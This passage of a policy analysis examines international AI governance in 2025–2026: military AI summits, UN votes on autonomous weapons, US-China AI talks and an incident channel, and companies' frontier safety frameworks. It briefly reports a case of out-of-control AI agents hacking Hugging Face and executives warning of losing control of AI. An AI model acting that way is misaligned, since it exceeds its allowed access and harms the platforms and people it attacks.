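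| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | AI that helps people make decisions should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" | Not mentioned |

The Hague text, REAIM's Call to Action (2023), asked very little of governments. They recognised that military AI has risks and invited one another to develop national strategies. The Seoul text, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), added a passage on nuclear weapons and encouraged countries to develop procedures to check that their use of AI is lawful. RSIS (2025) described it as a step up from the Hague text.

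Pathways to Action, the REAIM text from A Coruña, gives advice that a defence ministry could follow. It recommends that governments review the legality of AI weapons, build testing requirements into their purchasing, keep records that investigators can trace and appoint someone such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". It also suggests that countries visit one another's facilities and consider crisis communication arrangements to prevent unintended escalation.

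The texts became more specific about procedures, but the A Coruña text is weaker than the Seoul text on the use of force. It never uses "human control", and it lets the degree of human involvement vary with the circumstances. An expert commission set up by the Dutch government had recommended a permanent dialogue, a network of experts and a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that the A Coruña text left out all three.

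### The reasons governments gave

China's main objection to the Seoul text was the nuclear passage, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. This account is second-hand but plausible, because the United States, Britain and France had used almost the same sentence in a joint paper in August 2022, as the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows. The United States could endorse the passage without changing its policy, whereas China would have had to adopt a sentence that three other nuclear powers had written. China may have disliked the wording or the setting more than the idea, because Xi and Trump have since reached their own understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

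China still did not sign in A Coruña, although the text no longer included the nuclear passage. Waldersee reports no explanation from China or the United States for their decisions there. China may have had other objections, or it may have seen no reason to accept limits that the United States had refused. In The Hague, China had recommended working through the UN, as it usually does.

The American decision is easier to explain, because the administration changed between the two summits. A stricter line on nuclear weapons cannot be the reason, since the United States endorsed the Seoul text, which included the nuclear passage, and declined the A Coruña text, which did not. Just Security points to a January 2026 military AI strategy that calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and allows "any lawful use" of AI. A few months earlier, the Trump administration had told the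 UN that a resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over American forces. It also said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

Several attendees told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about their future relations, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. This is the closest thing to evidence that governments held back because of the United States, but the countries are not named. RSIS also mentions the tension, including European concern that the United States might annex Greenland.

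The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by avoiding limits whatever its rival does, but both do better if both accept limits than if neither does. He argued that rapid Russian and Chinese progress made it more urgent to develop military AI and to use it responsibly. The dilemma is a weak reason to reject the A Coruña text, which creates no legal duty. The Netherlands endorsed it, as did Ukraine, which was at war and had more reason than most to avoid limits.

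Poland and the Baltic states did not endorse the A Coruña text. Their fear of Russia, which also led them to leave the landmine treaty, is at least as good an explanation as a wish to follow Washington, on which they depend heavily for protection. They were already cautious before American policy changed. All four abstained in a UN vote on autonomous weapons in December 2024, when the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. Fear of Russia is not a complete explanation, though, since Romania and Ukraine abstained in the same vote and later endorsed the A Coruña text.

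### What the two powers accept elsewhere

The United States used the Hague summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration set out voluntary guidelines for armed forces, and other governments could join it. The Biden administration followed up with a plenary meeting and working groups, but Just Security reports that the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025.

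The United States has changed its position in a similar way in UN votes, while China's has been steadier. Since 2023 a General Assembly committee has voted every autumn on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The resolutions call for reports and talks but do not ban anything.

The 2023 vote was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia voted against and China abstained. In 2024 the committee voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the full General Assembly then approved the resolution 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, as Klare reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. China abstained again, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in either year.

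In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the latest total, apparently from autumn 2026, as 163 in favour. Support has stayed between 156 and 166 states.

The United States and Russia did oppose two other UN resolutions in November 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions, and one on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States had supported the general resolution a year earlier.

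Talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, under a 128-country convention on conventional weapons. The number of countries ready to negotiate from the current draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But any member can block an agreement.

On 21 November 2026 the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures (Reuters, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (*UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026) that the words "prohibitions and restrictions"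 were removed at Russia's insistence.

In Geneva, the powers remained part of the agreement, but Russia could remove wording it disliked. In A Coruña, no single government could stop the others from adopting a text, but the United States and China did not have to support it.

### Does a more demanding text cost signatures?

Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the A Coruña text, told Waldersee that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a voluntary document. The totals from the three summits only partly support this explanation. The Seoul text was more demanding than the Hague text, and slightly more countries endorsed it, although China endorsed only the Hague text. Far fewer countries endorsed the A Coruña text, but it was more demanding only about procedures.

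The date of the A Coruña summit also makes the totals hard to compare. The organisers had planned it for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks it lost momentum because of the delay. By February 2026 the United States had changed its policy and fallen out with its European allies, so even a repeat of the Seoul text might have attracted fewer signatures.

Two comparisons avoid most of this problem because the votes or endorsements came close together. On 6 November 2025, the UN committee voted on both the general resolution on military AI and the nuclear one. The nuclear resolution received 51 fewer votes in favour, mainly because many more countries abstained. The second comparison is from February 2026, when the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration about two weeks after declining the A Coruña text. The New Delhi declaration, which more than 80 other countries also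 endorsed, does not mention risk.

Both comparisons suggest that wording and subject affect support even when the political climate is the same, but they don't show that governments object to demanding texts as such. The nuclear resolution made only a modest request, that disarmament bodies address the issue urgently. It probably lost more votes because of its subject than because of its demands, since countries with nuclear weapons, and allies that rely on them, are wary of any outside discussion of how the weapons are controlled.

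A host that drops a difficult passage to win signatures may not get them. The A Coruña text dropped the nuclear passage that China had reportedly rejected, but neither China nor the United States signed it.

### Can the remaining countries set a standard?

RSIS argues that REAIM can continue without the United States and China because two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, created it. They have already taken its ideas to a wider audience by sponsoring the general UN resolutions on military AI. The 2025 resolution won 166 votes in committee despite American opposition, almost four times the number of countries that endorsed the A Coruña text.

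Much of the A Coruña text is also useful to a country acting alone. If the German army tests a targeting system properly, it is less likely to hit civilians by mistake, whatever the Chinese army does. The endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which all buy a lot of military equipment. If their defence ministries required suppliers to test systems and keep proper records, American companies would have to comply to win the contracts, and the standard could spread without the American government's agreement. The text does not oblige ministries to set such terms.

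Just Security is more doubtful. It argues that unless a major military power is strongly engaged, it will be harder for the principles to spread from country to country and gain acceptance from most governments.

The doubt is most justified for nuclear weapons and escalation. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed countries on the Spanish list. Their promises cannot keep a human in charge of an American, Russian or Chinese launch, and 45 other governments cannot set up a crisis line between Washington and Beijing.

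If the Geneva talks fail by 2028, Rauf expects the countries most committed to binding rules on autonomous weapons to be increasingly willing to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with landmines. That treaty could include the wording that Russia removed, but Russia would not have to join it. REAIM's future is less clear, because its third summit ended with no host named for a fourth.

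## Have direct talks and other gatherings taken the summits' place?

Neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping has attended an AI summit, but they met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they now discuss AI directly. The direct talks, which exclude other governments, have taken over part of the AI summits' original business, including how to test dangerous models and what to do when one goes wrong. The United States and China also each run gatherings for friendly countries, and the United Nations has opened a meeting to everyone.

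### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's trip to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first visit to China by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). The presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). Liu compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and concluded that they meant different things by stability. The Americans emphasised practical deals, while the Chinese emphasised a doctrine for the whole relationship. Liu considers this ambiguity useful to both governments.

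The AI agreements that followed have some of the same ambiguity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and the talks did not cover American limits on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

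Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he was concerned about AI agents running out of control and about non-state actors, including those in cyberspace.

On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry said the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* adds that He Lifeng and Scott Bessent led it. By the Chinese account, then, the two sides had already met once before the presidents announced the dialogue. The two governments had also discussed AI in May 2024, when Biden administration officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva, but those talks never had a second round.

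Putting AI into the trade talks gives the subject to senior officials who already meet regularly about tariffs. He Lifeng is a vice premier, the same rank as China's envoy to the Paris summit, and Bessent is a cabinet secretary, so both outrank the delegates their governments sent to New Delhi. But it also ties AI safety to a relationship that often breaks down for other reasons, so the AI talks might stop if the tariff truce collapsed.

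Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of what the presidents agreed, and the first four rows of the table compare them. The last row covers the Shenzhen meeting.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
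| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military decisions (Shenzhen) | Bessent reported an agreement on human involvement | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

The two September accounts match closely on substance, which is good evidence that the agreement is real, but they differ on the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese State Council still used "AI", as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The name itself hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason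 for caution when only American officials report that Xi agreed to something.

The Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

### A channel without published rules

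For an alert about an AI incident to be useful, a developer must first notice that its model has done something dangerous and tell its own government. An official must then decide that the incident is serious enough to report and contact the right office in the other government, where somebody must act on the warning. The presidents' agreement gives the two governments a way to contact each other, but its publicly known terms don't cover the other steps.

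Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent raised a case that shows the difficulty, in which out-of-control AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. Hong Kong Economic Journal reports that he blamed OpenAI's management, not the agents, and said AI labs could slow down whenever they liked. American officials could treat such an attack as a domestic matter between two companies. Chinese officials might want an immediate warning, since the same agents could attack a Chinese network next. Neither government's account settles which view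 would be right.

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was more clearly defined. The 1963 agreement on that line specified the equipment and the route of the cables, and a 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. An AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear explosion, so agreeing on a threshold for reporting will probably take longer. Without one, each side can decide that its own accidents don't count.

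A government also has a reason to keep quiet, because a warning would reveal to a rival what a model can do and how its developer lost control of it. And a direct line is useful only if someone answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Shenzhen, and then Miami

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Britain wanted something similar from the Bletchley Park summit, where the organisers kept China out of the session on testing.

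It isn't clear how much either side could share. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but participation is voluntary. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

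Two days after Bessent's speech, an editorial in the state-run China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supported dialogue but criticised Washington for promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. The American Commerce Department then tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the presidents met.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, at the APEC leaders' summit. The main result on AI concerned its military use, and the evidence for it comes from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from him: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

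The first promise would apply to a drone choosing a target, while the second would let the drone choose if a person had approved the operation. The second, narrower promise is probably closer to what the presidents discussed, because Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), but this general principle neither confirms nor rules out a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

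An earlier case suggests that direct talks can still achieve things summits can't. In September 2024 China declined to endorse the text of Seoul's military AI summit, reportedly because of a passage on human control of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use such weapons. The idea was much the same, but Xi could accept it in a private meeting between equals.

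It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 17 November EconoTimes still described it as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the presidents' conversation there as the promised exchange. That would satisfy the wording of the September agreement, but the presidents also had tariffs to discuss and are unlikely to have compared methods for testing models.

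Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, they are expected to deal with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. A published definition of a serious incident would be a better sign of progress on AI than another statement that the two sides will keep talking.

Both presidents are personally involved in the direct talks, which is what the AI summits most conspicuously lack. Each president can give orders to the officials responsible for the companies that build most frontier models. But other countries have not consented to the talks. The September agreement does not require either government to warn Kenya, for example, if an American or Chinese model causes a serious accident there.

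### The Shanghai conference and WAICO

China's main AI gathering is the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which combines a trade fair, an academic conference and a diplomatic meeting. Five central government bodies and the city government organised the 2026 edition, which ran from 17 to 20 July alongside a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Officials expected more than 1,400 guests, 140 forums and 300 new products, according to Tanner and colleagues.

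The day before Xi opened the conference, governments signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation at the 2025 conference, and Xi had promoted it at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting.

Twenty-nine countries signed. Asia Times (2026) reports that at the conference China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South. Those 28 nations and China are probably the 29 signatories.

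It is unclear what WAICO's members must do. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. The action plan that China's planning agency released at the conference covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. A member could do a great deal or very little in these areas. None of them implies a duty to test or limit frontier models, and most members have no frontier developers to which such a duty would apply.

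WAICO could still become a permanent organisation, which the AI summits have never been. A Kenyan or Pakistani ministry that wanted help training engineers could then ask its office at any time instead of waiting for a summit. China can also pay for much of this help itself, as it showed by announcing aid at the conference.

The organisation's weakness is its small membership of 29 countries, about 15% of the UN's members. The New Delhi declaration had roughly three times as many endorsements. Because China proposed, hosts and probably funds the organisation, it will also have trouble persuading American allies that its standards are neutral.

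Chinese commentators credit the conference with a larger effect. According to Asia Times, they argued that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after the new partnerships. Reuters first reported the planned talks on 21 July, four days after the conference opened, which fits this argument, but governments rarely plan such talks that quickly. In May, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had already discussed newly announced channels for consultation and dialogue.

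### Pax Silica

The American counterpart focuses more on supply chains than on AI policy. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths, which are metals used in many electronic components.

At a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten partners joined: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the number of signatories to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than a dozen other countries took part as affiliates. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement on AI that favours economic growth.

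Members have no binding duties. The founding declaration encourages them to work together on the technology supply chain, and they can seek American money to do so. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million. The plan is to build a digital platform that verifies the origin of shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals so they can clear customs faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will try it first, and other members may follow.

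This is modest, but more specific than anything in the New Delhi declaration. The choice of members also matters, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips. A group that includes the Netherlands and works with Taiwan could influence who can build frontier AI, which no AI summit has tried to do.

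Pax Silica isn't meant to make AI models safer, however. A secure supply of chips helps careless developers as much as careful ones. China is obviously the rival the group has in mind, so the group can't serve as a meeting place for the United States and China. At the UN in September, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised the idea of forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" over technology. He named no one, but he most likely meant Pax Silica.

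Pax Silica and WAICO both suit governments that want practical benefits from a powerful partner. A small country may get chips from Pax Silica and training from WAICO. Neither group asks its leading member to accept limits on its own developers, which would be the hard part of an agreement on frontier AI.

### Everyone at the table in Geneva

The United Nations has the broadest claim to represent the world, and it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states with companies, researchers and civil society. La Télé reported a lower count of more than 170 countries, which is still far more than at any AI summit.

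Governments also had more chance to influence the meeting than many have at a summit. The UN consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. The chairs came from two small countries, El Salvador and Estonia. In a later discussion at Brookings, an American think tank, several participants said they thought the Dialogue gave governments in the Global South their first real opportunity to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the Dialogue abstract.

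In the consultation, governments were the only group to put building their own skills and infrastructure first. Most of the others, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. Any meeting of this size will face the same disagreement, and a universal meeting that follows its member governments' wishes will spend much of its time on access to AI, as the New Delhi summit did.

The United States took part in the UN meeting at working level, through Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Her director, Michael Kratsios, had led the delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi, so judging by rank, the United States took the UN meeting less seriously. American companies were more willing to take part in UN efforts, and at another UN event that week, executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic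 joined a commission alongside the leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which presented its first report at the Dialogue, may outlast the Dialogue. The panel has 40 members and a three-year remit, and its chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. This short mandate is a surprising weakness, because many governments regard the Dialogue as the permanent alternative to the AI summits, which already have hosts through 2028.

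### A call for binding rules

On 21 September, as the UN's annual week of leaders' speeches began, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). They wanted mandatory safety testing, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) names the leaders of Finland and Norway among them.

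The call went well beyond any AI summit's text. The Seoul statement committed governments to work on thresholds for severe risks, but not to make testing compulsory. However, just over 20 countries supported the call, about a tenth of the UN and far fewer than supported the summit texts. It was also a request, so it gave the leaders who made it no power to test an American or Chinese model.

Two days later the Security Council discussed AI at a meeting France convened. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the members that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned of losing control of the future. Both wanted governments to set safeguards. Amodei was more specific, asking countries to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common testing standards, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders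 to UN* (2026).

The executives' evidence was awkward for a government that wants to protect American companies from regulation, because two of the most important companies were asking for it. Executives who ask for regulation may hope for rules that suit their own companies, but Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not ignore them "because they are right".

The United States and China were not persuaded. Kratsios told the Council that concerns about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure. Fu argued that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology and promoted open-source models, which suits Chinese developers. Open-source models are much harder to keep under the kind of control Amodei wanted.

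Of the bodies discussed here, only the Security Council could turn such requests into law, because its decisions can bind every UN member. However, the United States and China each have a veto, so either can block a Council decision, whereas their opposition to an AI summit only removes two names from a list.

The leaders of the smaller countries asked for shared incident reporting on Monday, and by Friday Trump and Xi had partly met that request by agreeing to report incidents to each other. The leaders can't be credited with the agreement, because Bessent had proposed the channel before they made their call. But the two powers were willing to adopt the idea, provided that they controlled the arrangement and nobody else took part.

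### What is left for the summits

The direct talks can't explain the junior delegations at New Delhi. Kratsios and his Chinese counterpart attended in February 2026, seven months before Bessent and He first discussed AI. The talks might raise or lower the rank of the officials the two governments send to Geneva in June 2027. Officials who have a private channel may see less need for a public meeting, but they may also have an agreement to present there.

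Climate diplomacy gives some reason to hope that direct talks can help wider agreements rather than replace them. In November 2014 Xi and President Obama jointly announced targets for their countries' emissions. This made a wider agreement easier by removing the excuse that the two largest emitters were doing nothing, and a year later nearly every government adopted the Paris Agreement. If Washington and Beijing agreed on how to test a model before release, other governments could adopt the method at a summit, and their regulators could require it.

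That would depend on the two countries publishing what they had agreed. The Obama announcement contained dates and figures that others could build on, but the AI agreements of 2026 contain no figures and only one date, that of the next exchange.

Summits also remain one of the few places where the United States and China accept the same text on AI as dozens of other countries. WAICO and Pax Silica cannot offer this, because each belongs to one side. The G7, which invited AI executives to a working lunch with its leaders at Évian in June 2026, does not include China. The G7 discussed sharing information about incidents, so the United States may end up discussing the same problem separately with its allies and with China.

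The summits' strongest competitor may be the G20, which includes the United States, China and most of the large middle powers, and whose meetings leaders usually attend. Britain takes over its presidency for 2027. Miliband told the Security Council that his government would make control of AI central to the discussions and seek a single set of global safety standards. Britain would be trying for the second time in four years to get the United States and China to agree on the dangers of frontier AI, this time at a meeting their presidents might attend. Kratsios, replying for the United States at the same session, rejected new global structures for AI.

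## How much legitimacy have the AI summits lost through absence?

The AI summits have kept the support of governments but lost a good deal of respect among experts. They have also changed what some companies and governments do, though mostly through agreements from the first two meetings. Support and respect are measures of perceived legitimacy, while changes in behavior are a measure of results, so a summit can do well on one measure and badly on another. The absence of presidents explains little of the decline on any of the three.

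### Support from governments

Endorsements rose from 28 countries at Bletchley Park to at least 86 in New Delhi. The United States and China have sent delegations to all four summits, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have agreed to host the next two. By contrast, the most recent summit in the military AI series ended without a host for the next one.

The rise in endorsements overstates support for the summits, because governments endorse a text more readily when it requires less of them. Hosting is better evidence of support, since it takes money and officials' time. But hosts also expect investment and publicity, so a country's willingness to host shows only that the event is useful to that country.

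Less encouragingly, governments still attend the AI summits, but some of those most worried about frontier AI are taking their most ambitious proposals elsewhere. In September 2026, nine months before the Geneva summit, leaders of more than 20 countries called at the United Nations for binding safety measures. Britain, which founded the summit series, wants to pursue global safety standards through the G20.

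### What experts and journalists criticise

Experts criticised the summits even while the United States supported them. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, October 2024) objected to "AI summit pageantry", meaning grand meetings that often produce only symbolic declarations and voluntary promises. By then, the American vice president had taken part in both summits and her government had endorsed both texts.

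The criticism grew harsher after Paris. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who called the summit statement's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Perrigo found that the New Delhi summit was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for India as a venue for diplomacy. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) object to the influence of technology companies and to the exclusion of civil society groups from the main discussions on the day the chief executives spoke. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, was more positive, telling Perrigo she liked that India had made it credible to talk about happiness and welfare.

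These critics object to vague texts, sales pitches and the choice of speakers, and none of them argues that a summit failed because a president did not attend. But they are a small and mostly Western group, and those who care most about catastrophic risk would probably have disliked any summit that moved on to other subjects. An Indian official who judged the New Delhi summit by its investment deals would have been much happier with it.

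### The companies' promises from Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the clearest test of the summits' effect on conduct. Sixteen companies made them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, at what level it would consider those risks intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. The details were due before the Paris summit, according to the law firm Freshfields.

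*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The table uses the company lists in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

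| Published a safety framework? | Companies |
|---|---|
| Yes (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower (2) | IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which covered AI that runs on its devices |
| No (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

A government's support for the summits is a poor guide to whether its companies published the frameworks they had promised. Nine of the 11 American companies did, although their government refused the Paris text, compared with only three of the nine companies from other countries. None of the three Chinese companies published one, but neither did Mistral, from France, which hosted the summit where the frameworks were due, or the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates, the host for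 2028.

Many of the published frameworks also fall short of the promise. In METR's comparison, only six set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and include conditions for halting both a model's release and its development. They belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42, which make up 30% of the companies that signed.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has since criticised four of those six on this point. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach a dangerous threshold. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The institute's objection to Anthropic concerns version 3.0 of its safety policy, from February 2026.

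Many commitments in AI companies' safety frameworks are too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would score 54%.

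The summit also didn't prompt every framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, and the Seoul commitments drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). So companies wrote at most nine frameworks because of Seoul.

Signing without publishing seems to have made little difference. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave an F for safety frameworks to both Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not. They gave a D- to both Zhipu (now Z.ai), which signed, and Alibaba's cloud business, which did not.

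The promises have had more effect where lawmakers took up the same idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define measurable levels of risk. The Future of Life Institute links the latest round of fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. California's law did not depend on a president attending a summit, and it passed while the federal government was rejecting global rules.

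Companies still make safety promises, but no longer mainly at the AI summits. IAPS found the New Delhi promises much milder than those from Seoul, because they concerned sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. In September 2026, six of the 20 companies behind the Seoul commitments agreed a plan with the White House for independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, several developers signed ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

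### The safety report without American backing

The International AI Safety Report has survived the American change of policy better than the companies' pause pledges have survived competition. Governments agreed at Bletchley Park to support this scientific report. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union nominated members of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

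The United States backed the report's first edition but declined to back the second, which China supported. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* recounts that Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed the American decision. The refusal weakened the report's authority somewhat, especially as most leading AI developers are American. It did not stop publication or change the findings, because the experts had full control over the content.

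Governments have continued to use the report. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American policy specialists and others who met at Brookings in July 2026 noted that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's incident-reporting rules draw on it. This is a second-hand account of a private discussion, but it suggests that the report can influence law in both countries without both governments endorsing it.

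The International AI Safety Report depends much more on Britain than on the United States. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, and the secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. If a future British government stopped supporting it, the report would quickly need a new host.

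RUSI and Transformer both say the organisers of the Paris summit relegated discussion of the report to a back room, while companies presented their safety frameworks in nearby hotels. American hostility was not the cause, because the United States still supported that edition of the report.

### The network of safety institutes

Governments at Seoul also wanted more cooperation between their AI safety institutes. The resulting network linked institutes or similar offices in Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States with the European AI Office. It has never included China.

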